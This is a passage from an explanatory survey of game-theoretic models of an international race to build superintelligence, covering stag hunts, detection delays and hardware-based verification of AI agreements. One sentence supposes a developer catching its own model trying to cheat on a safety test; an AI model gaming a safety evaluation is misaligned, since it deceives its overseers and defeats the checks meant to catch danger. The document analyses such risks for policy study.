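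Even without a war, a system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power would endanger its own makers if they lost control of it. The sudden progress needed for a decisive lead would also leave them little time to develop ways to control the system. And if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country as well as others.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, compared with two in three for the stag hunt in Table 2. They therefore think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

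In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for a mutual race, 4 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks. With that change alone, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because each side still prefers 4 to 3 if the other holds back, and 1 to 0 if the other races. It becomes a stag hunt only if the payoff for racing alone falls below 3. They set that payoff at 2, but this is the weak point of the argument because they assume the figure rather than derive it.

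Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why winning might be worth less than advocates expect. A small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival. The rival could also catch up by stealing the leader's model. On a five-level scale of computer security, where level 5 can keep out the best-resourced states, AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 in 2025. A rival about to lose might sabotage the leader's data centres. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues more generally that going fast is not clearly in even a selfish developer's interest.

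Some of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe would be smaller for a state that raced alone, because it could take its time over safety if its rival had verifiably stopped. Advocates of racing can reasonably reply that they hope for this situation. The state would still risk being attacked, since a rival that had kept the agreement would be even more alarmed to discover a breach.

Katzke and Futerman also explain how a rational state could race despite the danger. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Building seems less risky, so it builds. If a HEM lowered its estimate of the chance that China would go ahead to 5%, the same reasoning would lead it to hold back.

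### The risk at which racing alone stops paying

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by someone who teaches philosophy on the discussion forum LessWrong, works out how large the danger must be before racing alone becomes a mistake. It replies to two sceptics about treaties. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control equilibrium looked extremely unstable, because a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash wrote in 2026 that deterrence could not work unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%".

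In the post's model, the present state of the world is worth 0, winning is worth *V*′, losing is worth −*V*′ and a catastrophe is worth −*D*. The winner loses control of its AI with probability *p*, which is a catastrophe for both sides. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone is certain to win the race, so its expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*V*′ − *pD*. This is negative when

*p* > *V*′ / (*V*′ + *D*).

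The race is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. If a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, so Ash's figure is roughly right in that case. The threshold falls to 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post treats a factor of nine as conservative, because a catastrophe could mean human extinction, and notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more.

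The ratio of *D* to *V*′ depends on values, and leaders may not share those of their citizens. A reader of the post pointed out that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. Such a leader would have a much higher threshold.

The worse it is to lose, the more a state must trust its rival before holding back. The threshold stays the same, because it concerns a state whose rival is holding back. Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. A state that puts the risk at 12% should hold back only if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will too. At a risk of 15% it needs to be 63% sure, and at 20% it needs to be 44% sure. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a state that puts the risk at 20% needs to be 62% sure instead of 44%. Cooperation therefore becomes possible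 once the risk passes the threshold, but just above it a state needs to be nearly certain that its rival will hold back.

The post assumes that a lone racer is certain to win, which may make racing look more attractive than it is. A rival that discovered the breach could start its own project and finish first. If the side that defects first has a 75% chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, instead of 100%, the 10% threshold falls to about 5%. The post also assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds, which requires every other country and company to hold back too.

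### Four outcomes when a careful state can still win

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so its safety level is 0.85. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1 and can still win. The paper bases the 15% on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers. It reports that 38% to 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad.

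A state receives a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses to a safe rival, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*. Each state's chance of winning depends on their gap in capability and on technological uncertainty. When uncertainty is low, a state with even a small lead in capability nearly always wins.

If two equally capable states compete with a full winner's advantage (*W* = 1) and an uncertainty of 0.1, each has a 50% chance of winning when they make the same choice. If one races and the other pauses, the formulas give the racer an 82% chance.

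Suppose first that the rival pauses. A state that also pauses has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If it races instead, it gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), or about 0.69 − 0.12*C*. Pausing is better when *C* is above about 1.6.

Now suppose that the rival races. If the state also races, it gets 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C*, or 0.425 − 0.15*C*. If it pauses, it gets about 0.18 − 0.12*C*. Pausing is better only if *C* is above about 8.9. This second threshold is high because pausing alone reduces the chance of a catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, while reducing the state's own chance of winning from 50% to 18%.

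Roussel and colleagues name four outcomes. In Preemption, both states race when the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. In Trust, where the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, with equilibria at both states racing and both states pausing. In Safe Harmony, where the ratio is above 8.9, both states pause. Subversion can occur only when one state is more capable than the other. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the state behind it races in the hope of catching up.

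The same formulas show how much confidence a state needs before it pauses.

**Table 9. Confidence needed before pausing, for equally capable states**

| Cost of a catastrophe (safe win = 1) | How sure a state must be that its rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 1 | It races even if it is certain |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 6 | 13% |
| 8 | 3% |
| 10 | It pauses whatever it expects |

Assurance can change the outcome only when the harm from a catastrophe falls in the middle band, and it matters most at the lower end of that band. Suppose a HEM raises each state's confidence from 50% to 90%. If the harm is 2, the states pause instead of racing. If it is 4, they would have paused at 50% anyway. If it is 1, they race even at 100% confidence.

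The band shifts with the other assumptions. It runs from about 0.8 to 5.9 if the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, and from about 0.8 to 2.2 if uncertainty rises from 0.1 to 0.2. With either change, states are willing to pause at a lower level of fear of a catastrophe.

The formulas imply that a large enough gap in capability eliminates the Trust band. With a full winner's advantage and an uncertainty of 0.1, this happens once the leader would win more than about 79% of races in which both sides made the same choice. If the leader would win 88% of them, it pauses whatever the weaker state does once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4, but the weaker state keeps racing until the harm exceeds 3.6. Between those figures, proof that the leader has paused does not stop the weaker state from racing.

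This may matter for the United States and China, which may not be equal rivals. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not much more than OpenAI alone was using, though compute is only one ingredient of capability.

Roussel and colleagues present their result as a case for a moratorium on superintelligence, but in their model a mutual pause still ends with one state winning. Each state gets 0.5 because it has an even chance of building superintelligence safely and winning. If the winner's advantage is total, the loser gets nothing. The modelled pause is therefore two careful development programmes rather than a halt. A government considering a real moratorium would compare racing with keeping the present balance of power. The LessWrong post and the flexHEG model in the next section treat restraint this way.

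It is unclear which band governments are in. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising since 2023. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit, new safety institutes and the US executive order of October 2023, which has since been revoked. These are signs of concern, but *C* represents concern relative to the value of winning, and none of them measures that.

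### When the racers are after profit

Companies may weigh a catastrophe differently from states. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines two firms that care only about their own profits. The question became topical in September 2026, when Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon supported the idea.

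In the model, each firm can change its speed of development at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed *g*, on a scale where the maximum development speed is 1. While the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm can race by developing at full speed, or pace by keeping level with the threshold, which carries no risk.

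Fudenberg and Koh find the same three bands of risk. If the risk from racing is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. When a firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own progress and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's, the boundaries between the bands are at disaster rates of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that *g* is 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

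In the low-risk band, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither wants an agreement and they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The public might want one, because the firms in this model count only their own lost profits and ignore the harm a disaster does to everyone else. Hardware that helped the firms trust each other would make no difference here, and it would take a regulator to slow them down.

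Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of 1 − *g* for every unit of time before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. Pacing fails in the low-risk band however short the delay in detection, while in the high-risk band it can survive any delay. In the middle band, pacing is possible only if the delay does not exceed some maximum. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with an outside evaluator that works inside the company, such as the research organisation METR. A HEM that recorded training runs as they happened could also shorten it, if the rival could see enough of the record to tell that a race had begun.

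## How would verifiable safety measures change the payoffs?

Verification could affect a race between developers in four ways. It could make each developer more confident that the other is following the agreed safety measures. It could reduce the lead a developer gains by cheating before its rival responds. It could let a cautious developer prove that it is being cautious. It could also provide the evidence needed to impose an agreed penalty.

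Verification can make a state more confident that its rival is complying, but it does not change the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman distinguish it from commitment for this reason. A strong enough commitment device makes cooperation a state's best choice whatever its rival does, whereas a state that can only verify its rival's compliance would still defect if the rival did. Verification is still enough for cooperation in a stag hunt, where each state does best by cooperating if the other does. Katzke and Futerman expect verification to matter most at the start of an agreement, since each year of observed compliance would add to trust.

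However, faster information does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop development permanently and learn of the other's decision after a delay. Each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria, and speeding up detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which firms stop immediately. A firm that will soon learn that its rival has stopped can keep developing until then, so neither wants to stop first. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still. If restrictions took effect for both firms on the same date, with checks from the first day, this might avoid some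 of the waiting.

Proof that a developer is being cautious could be useful even without a treaty. Aarne and Petrie suggest that developers could publish verifiable safety results as a confidence-building measure, which would reduce the pressure on others to cut corners. If flexHEG devices were scarce, developers could use them only to test finished models and leave the training runs unverified. The devices could also make warnings believable. If a developer caught its model trying to cheat on a safety test, it might want to alert its rivals, but they might suspect a trick to slow them down. A signed record of the incident would be harder to dismiss, and rivals who believed it would raise their own estimates of the danger.

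*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that an unconditional promise to cooperate cannot overcome a prisoner's dilemma, because the other side does better by exploiting it. A promise to cooperate only if the other side does can overcome it, but whoever makes that promise has to know what the other side did. In the model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers promise to work safely if their rivals promise the same, and either the rival or an outside institution can punish a developer that breaks its promise. These penalties also depend on evidence that the developer broke its promise.

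When verification detects more breaches, a smaller penalty is enough to deter them. In the prisoner's dilemma of Table 1, a developer that defects alone gets 5 instead of 4, so a penalty of slightly more than 1 would deter it if every breach were penalized. If half of all breaches go unnoticed, the penalty has to exceed 2. If 90% go unnoticed, the penalty has to exceed 10, which may be more than any rival or regulator can impose.

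### A model of an agreement that one side can break

Aarne and Petrie combine the danger, the prize and the head start in a model of two states that already have an agreement. Keeping the agreement preserves the present balance of power, which is worth 1 to each state. Winning an unrestricted race is worth *V*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If one state secretly breaks the agreement, the other abandons it when it finds out, and both race. The race ends in a catastrophe with probability *p*. If it does not, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability *q*.

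The first defector receives *V* only if there is no catastrophe and it also wins the race. The probability of both is (1 − *p*)*q*, so its expected payoff from defecting is *V*(1 − *p*)*q*. It gets 1 by keeping the agreement, so the agreement holds as long as

*V*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1, or equivalently *q* < 1 / [*V*(1 − *p*)].

Verification mainly affects *q*, the defector's chance of winning. If the rival discovers a breach immediately, the defector has no head start, and equal rivals each have a 50% chance of winning. The longer the breach goes unnoticed, the closer *q* gets to 1.

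Aarne and Petrie's main example sets *V* at 1.5 and *p* at 0.1, so *V*(1 − *p*) is 1.35 and *q* has to stay below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. A state would therefore break the agreement only if it expected that doing so would give it at least a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think a flexHEG-based system could plausibly detect cheating quickly enough to make odds that good very unlikely.

They set *V* at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10, while a state content with what it has would put it near 1. They based *p* on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They doubled that figure because it allows for the possibility that countries cooperate, and because respondents probably left out indirect disasters such as a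 war between great powers.

With these values, the speed of detection determines which game the two states are playing. Table 10 gives the payoffs for a *q* of 0.9 and a *q* of 0.6, assuming that neither state has an advantage in a race they start together.

**Table 10. One state's payoff when *V* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.1**

| Outcome | Slow detection (*q* = 0.9) | Fast detection (*q* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
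| Both keep the agreement | 1 | 1 |
| It defects first | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| Both race from the start | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| The other defects first | 0.14 | 0.54 |

The game between developers is a prisoner's dilemma when detection is slow and a stag hunt when it is fast. The prize and the danger are the same in both cases, so a hardware-enabled mechanism could change the game by speeding up detection, even if developers value winning just as much.

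Fast detection also raises the payoff of a state that keeps the agreement when the other defects, from 0.14 to 0.54. Better detection therefore reduces the trust that an agreement requires, besides giving each side more reason to trust the other. When *q* is 0.7, a state should keep the agreement only if it is at least 83% sure that the other will. When *q* is 0.6, it needs to be 42% sure, and when *q* is 0.5, any chance that the other will keep it is enough.

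### How far detection can compensate for a larger prize

The limit on *q* falls quickly as winning becomes more valuable.

**Table 11. The highest *q* at which an agreement holds**

| Value of winning | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.33 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V* = 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.83 | over 0.99 | any |
| *V* = 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| *V* = 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.42 | just under 0.50 | 0.67 |

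Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is quite sensitive to *V*. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, raising *V* from 1.5 to 2 lowers the limit from 0.74 to 0.56, so a defector needs only slightly better than even odds. With *V* at 2, the risk would have to rise to about a third to bring the limit up to 0.75.

Between equal rivals, even instant detection cannot reduce *q* below 0.5, so it cannot sustain an agreement whose limit is 0.5 or lower. The limit falls to 0.5 when *V*(1 − *p*) reaches 2. At a 10% risk, that happens when winning is worth about 2.2 times as much as the present balance of power. An even race is then worth at least as much to each side as the present balance, so neither state gains from the agreement, however well the hardware verifies compliance.

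At the other extreme, the danger can be so great that defecting is never worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie write that cooperation is stable for every *q* if *p* exceeds 1/*V*, but the correct threshold is 1 − 1/*V*. A defector that is certain to win has a *q* of 1 and an expected payoff of *V*(1 − *p*), which is below the 1 it would get from cooperating only if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*V*. The two formulas agree when *V* is 2. When *V* is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% instead of 67%, so agreements are safer than the paper's formula implies. When *V* is 3, the correct threshold is 67% instead of 33%, so the formula makes agreements look safer than they are. A state that saw a 40% risk of catastrophe but was sure of winning would then expect 1.8 from defecting.

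### How often the rival has to catch a cheat

The designers of a verification system cannot measure *q* directly, but they can estimate *d*, the probability that the system would catch cheating in time. Aarne and Petrie do not relate the two, but a simple extension of the model does. If a developer that cheats without being caught in time always wins the race, and timely detection makes the race even again, then *q* = 0.5*d* + (1 − *d*), or 1 − *d*/2.

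At a 10% risk of catastrophe, *d* must be above 52% for the agreement to hold if *V* is 1.5, and above 89% if *V* is 2. The agreement holds without any detection if *V* is 1.1, and fails even with perfect detection if *V* is 2.3. A verification system that detects violations two times in three could therefore be good enough for states that are fairly content with their position, but too weak for more ambitious ones.

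Both of the extension's assumptions are extreme. A developer that cheats undetected might still lose the race, which would lower the required detection rate. But a developer that is caught would probably keep part of its lead, which would raise the rate. If it still had a 60% chance of winning, the required rate would rise from 52% to 65% when *V* is 1.5, and no rate would be high enough when *V* is 2.

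*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that a detection rate of about 32% could be enough to deter cheating. It models two countries that pause development, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond in time, and 1.0 if the other responds and both race. A secret advance therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so it is not worthwhile once the chance of failure reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. In the extension above, with *V* at 1.5, a secret advance gains 0.35 if it succeeds and loses 0.325 if it fails, so the required rate is 52%. The required rate thus depends on both the gain from cheating and how much worse an open race is than cooperation.

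At first the follower in Gan's example would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Monitoring that takes 31 months on average to find a secret programme would be enough to deter the follower, because there is a 32% chance of finding the programme within the first 12 months. But a follower that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of going undetected during that time. To cut that to 10%, the two countries would need monitoring about six times as intensive. A government may want this extra protection if it doubts that its rival calculates as the model assumes.

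In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that pace themselves to safety research, pacing can survive a longer delay in detection when the race is more dangerous. With the growth rates used in the previous section, a constant disaster rate above the safety threshold, and a discount rate of 3, the model's formulas imply that raising the disaster rate from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the longest delay pacing can survive about sevenfold.

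### Whether the threat is believable, and for how long

A threat to resume the race deters cheating only if the potential cheater believes it. The threat is believable in Gan's main example because a betrayed country gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts its own programme and 0.6 if it continues to wait.

Greater danger can make a threat to race in response to cheating less believable, because a second racer adds to the risk. In the scenario behind Gan's model, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the start of the pause. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race too. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research done during the pause has made a race more survivable. This problem doesn't arise in Aarne and Petrie's model, which treats losing the race as being as bad as a catastrophe, so a betrayed state has nothing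 to lose by racing.

The time available for a response also shrinks as a pause goes on. Both countries in Gan's model keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive. After 18.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country more than it gains from the agreement.

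**Table 12. How long the agreement in Gan's example can last**

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

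Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The direction of each change is more informative. Cheaper HEMs and slower growth in the number of chips would help an agreement last. A government would also need to keep its own programme ready to restart, though its rival might find that readiness suspicious.

In the last row of the table, the agreement includes verified safety research. In the main example, the risk of catastrophe is 10% even if both countries comply. It falls to 6.8% if the follower has to match the leader's safety research and can prove that it does. Cooperation becomes more valuable, while cheating and racing are worth the same as before, so both countries are willing to pay for more monitoring and need less of it. Verifying the research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer if that cost rose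 by less than 27%.

Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. That is too short for an agreement to begin in the main example, but it would be long enough if monitoring cost half as much.

### Should chips report violations or prevent them?

The models so far assume that states can break an agreement whenever they choose, as they could under a verification-based agreement. Under a ruleset-based agreement, in which the chips block forbidden work, a state would first have to defeat the controls on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie think ruleset-based agreements would probably be less stable than verification-based ones, despite this obstacle.

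Their main reason is the speed of the response. Under a verification-based agreement, nothing restricts either side's chips, so a state that discovers a breach can respond at once. *q* therefore stays fairly close to 0.5. Under a ruleset-based agreement, a cheating state may have spent years secretly learning to bypass the controls. Its rival's chips would keep blocking forbidden work until the rival found its own bypass or the parties approved new rules. If the two types of agreement had the *q* values of Table 10, 0.6 for the verification-based one and 0.9 for the ruleset-based one, only the verification-based agreement would hold.

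The size of the advantage would depend on how the bypass worked. If technicians had to open each device by hand, cheating would spread slowly and the rival might notice before it mattered, but a flaw in the software or firmware could remove the restrictions from a very large number of chips at once. The state that found the flaw might also be able to block any change to the rules by withholding its signature, and remain the only state with unrestricted chips. Aarne and Petrie think the possibility of such a one-sided failure could make ruleset-based agreements unacceptable to important states.

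Verification-based agreements have a different weakness. They can collapse very suddenly, because each side would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately turn them to dangerous work that the agreement had banned. A state that openly left a ruleset-based agreement would have to start making chips without the controls, which would give others time to react. The danger of a sudden collapse may discourage cheating. If it raised *p* from 0.1 to 0.2, with *V* at 1.5, the limit on *q* would rise from 0.74 to 0.83. But if someone cheated anyway, the resulting race would be twice as likely to end in catastrophe.

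Aarne and Petrie would prefer a ruleset if even a brief breach could do catastrophic damage or give a state a decisive advantage, because detection would then come too late for any response. Since verification could work almost in real time, the breach would have to have one of these effects within hours. They did not consider that particularly plausible in April 2025.

An agreement could also combine the two approaches, with chips blocking the training of the most dangerous kinds of model and only reporting on other work. Offline licences could help in cases where a government might be hiding chips it claims to have lost. The other parties could refuse to renew the missing chips' licences, which would allow a government that really had lost its chips to regain its rivals' trust.

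Agreements must also survive small breaches. Aarne and Petrie's model treats any breach as the end of the agreement, but they think real states could recover from a breach that gave the cheat only a small lead. Discovering one secret data centre would raise suspicions about others, so the offender might have to accept more intrusive inspections for a while.

### Would the leader join?

A state that is well ahead may prefer to race from the start. Suppose the leader would win an unrestricted race 80% of the time if there were no catastrophe. With *V* at 1.5 and *p* at 0.1, the values in Aarne and Petrie's main example, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, and an equal agreement is worth 1. The leader would therefore stay out unless the agreement offered it at least 1.08. Aarne and Petrie conclude that such a leader might still join at other plausible values. It would accept an equal agreement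 if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%.

They suggest that the weaker state could offer concessions, and it would still be better off than if it raced. Racing is worth only 0.27 to the weaker state, because it would win 20% of the time. If it could transfer 0.08 to the leader without any further loss, it would still have 0.92. Even if *V* were 2, it could raise the leader's payoff to the necessary 1.44 and keep 0.56, compared with 0.36 from racing.

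However, a concession large enough to persuade the leader to join might not be enough to stop it from cheating later. If secretly defecting first would raise the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 90%, its expected payoff from cheating would be 1.22, and the weaker state would have to concede 0.22 instead of 0.08. Faster detection would reduce the extra amount, so the weaker state has a particular interest in good verification. If the concession were a higher compute limit, it would also improve the leader's chances in a race if the agreement broke down.

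In Gan's model, a larger lead makes the follower the harder country to satisfy. Gan assumes that an agreement preserves each country's existing share of power, whereas Aarne and Petrie assume that it divides the benefits equally. If the leader's share rises from 50% to 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, and cooperation is possible only until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. Negotiators would therefore have to find terms between an equal split and the existing shares that give the leader enough to join and the follower enough that it would not rather cheat.

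Agreement may also be harder to reach once a race is under way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players that are already racing and must decide when to deploy a powerful AI. A catastrophe would harm both equally, whoever caused it, so each player would suffer the same harm whether it deployed first or second. The prospect of a catastrophe therefore gives neither player a reason to wait, however severe it would be. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a greater danger always favours the agreement because each state can still prevent the race by not defecting, whereas Tan's players expect their rivals to deploy anyway.

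Tan expects verification to slow the race during development but leave it unstable near the end, when one side might be able to finish before the other could respond. Tan proposes that the winner share the prize. In Aarne and Petrie's model, with *V* at 2 and *p* at 0.1, a state certain of winning expects 1.8 from defecting. If it had to give the loser 45% of the prize, it would expect 0.99 and have no reason to defect.

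This promise is hard to rely on because a state would have to keep it just after breaking another. Petrie and colleagues describe a way to use hardware to share some of the benefits in advance. The leader could install its models on flexHEG devices in the other state's data centres, giving that state permanent, private access without letting it copy or alter them. This would work for models the leader had declared, but a state that had trained a more powerful one in secret could keep it to itself.

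## Which assumptions does the claim of stable cooperation rest on?

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, the limit on *q*, the first defector's chance of winning, is 0.74, and instant detection would keep *q* near 0.5. Much of this apparently large margin for error depends on simplifications in the model. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several of these and think their basic conclusions would hold in a more realistic version, but they give few numbers.

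### How bad is it to lose?

The model assigns a value of 0 to both losing the race and a catastrophe. This makes the agreement more stable, because a state that cheats and then loses gets nothing. Aarne and Petrie concede that this assumption is probably unrealistic. States would presumably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI, and if losing were less bad than a catastrophe, cheating would be somewhat more tempting.

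Aarne and Petrie do not calculate how much more tempting, but their model is easy to extend. Suppose a defeated state keeps something worth *L*, on the scale where the present balance of power is worth 1. If there is no catastrophe, a defector gets *V* when it wins and *L* when it loses, so the agreement holds as long as

(1 − *p*)[*qV* + (1 − *q*)*L*] < 1.

With *V* at 1.5 and *p* at 0.1, the limit on *q* falls from 0.74 to 0.61 when *L* is 0.5 and to 0.44 when *L* is 0.8. Even instant detection cannot meet the limit of 0.44, and the agreement becomes impossible once *L* passes about 0.72.

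**Table 13. The highest *q* at which an agreement holds when *V* is 1.5**

| Value of losing | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 0 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| *L* = 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| *L* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| *L* = 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

A state that loses the AI race might still keep much of its security if it has nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligent AI would be unlikely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An enormous number of things would have to go right on the first attempt at a disarming strike, and the attacker could not rehearse it realistically. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks,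 deploy decoys, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country beforehand. Invading a state that can still destroy some of the invader's cities would remain very dangerous.

If Fearon is right, *L* is well above 0 for both the United States and China. But *V* is then also lower, because the winner cannot conquer its rival. With *V* at 1.2 and *L* at 0.8, the limit on *q* is 0.78, slightly higher than in the original example. The agreement is least stable when defeat is mild but the prize is still large, for instance if the winner would become vastly richer and leave its rival alone.

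*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that gains a decisive advantage and must decide whether to use it against its rival. The state wants to convince the rival beforehand that it will hold back, because a rival that expects the advantage to be used against it may attack first. A believable promise of restraint would raise *L*. It would lower *V* only to the extent that the winner gave up something valuable by keeping the promise.

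*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses doubt that anyone can make predictions about disarming a nuclear power, and compares such speculation to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. On this view, the main question is whether humans would stay in control at all. Uncertainty about human control is a reason to raise *p*, which would make the agreement more stable.

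Defenders of the agreement can also answer that a catastrophe is worse than its value in the model. If defeat stays at 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1, the limit on *q* rises from 0.74 to 0.81. If a catastrophe is worth less than −3.5, even a certain victory would not justify defecting. The "conservative" figure for a catastrophe in the LessWrong post on the prisoner's dilemma corresponds to −8 on this scale. So the fact that defeat is better than catastrophe can count for or against the agreement, depending on which of the two has the wrong value in the model. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Chips that report compliance do little to change those beliefs.

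### When one side sees no danger

Fear of a catastrophe restrains both states in the model because both assign it the same probability, *p*. If one state puts the probability at zero, its limit on *q* falls from 0.74 to 0.67. In the extension that relates *q* to detection, its rival would then need a 67% chance of catching cheating in time, up from 52%. That change is fairly small, but if the unworried state also values winning at 2, or also expects to keep half of what it has after a defeat, the limit falls to 0.5, which even instant detection cannot meet.

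Besides citing the survey behind their 10%, Aarne and Petrie argue that very low estimates of risk can be disregarded because states would hardly be negotiating an agreement if they saw little danger. That is a reasonable argument about states' views when they sign, but a government can become less worried afterwards. President Trump revoked the US requirement to report large training runs less than 15 months after his predecessor introduced it. A state might also sign without believing in the danger, to slow down a rival that was ahead.

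States that agree on the probability of a disaster may still differ in how much they want to avoid it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, suggest that democracies may care more than autocracies about avoiding one. In their model, a democracy takes less care when it faces an autocracy than when it faces another democracy, because the autocracy's corner-cutting puts it under pressure. They infer the difference in concern from research on military casualties and do not measure it for AI. The same effect would occur whichever side was less concerned.

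### Does knowing more about a rival calm a race?

Verification is meant to reassure rivals, but a system that shows whether a rival is complying may also reveal that rival's capabilities. Sarah Kreps argues in Kreps and colleagues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities, so a more transparent race could be more stable. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results only partly support this.

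Their model adds luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which whoever has the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, always wins. The "decisiveness" of the race, *m*, determines how much luck matters. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20.

States that learn each other's capabilities don't have much reason to skimp on safety if one is far ahead, but if they are close, a small cut in safety could decide the race. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps in the early stages of research, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer in the final stage. This is a problem for verification, because rivals would most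 want to check on each other in the final stage.

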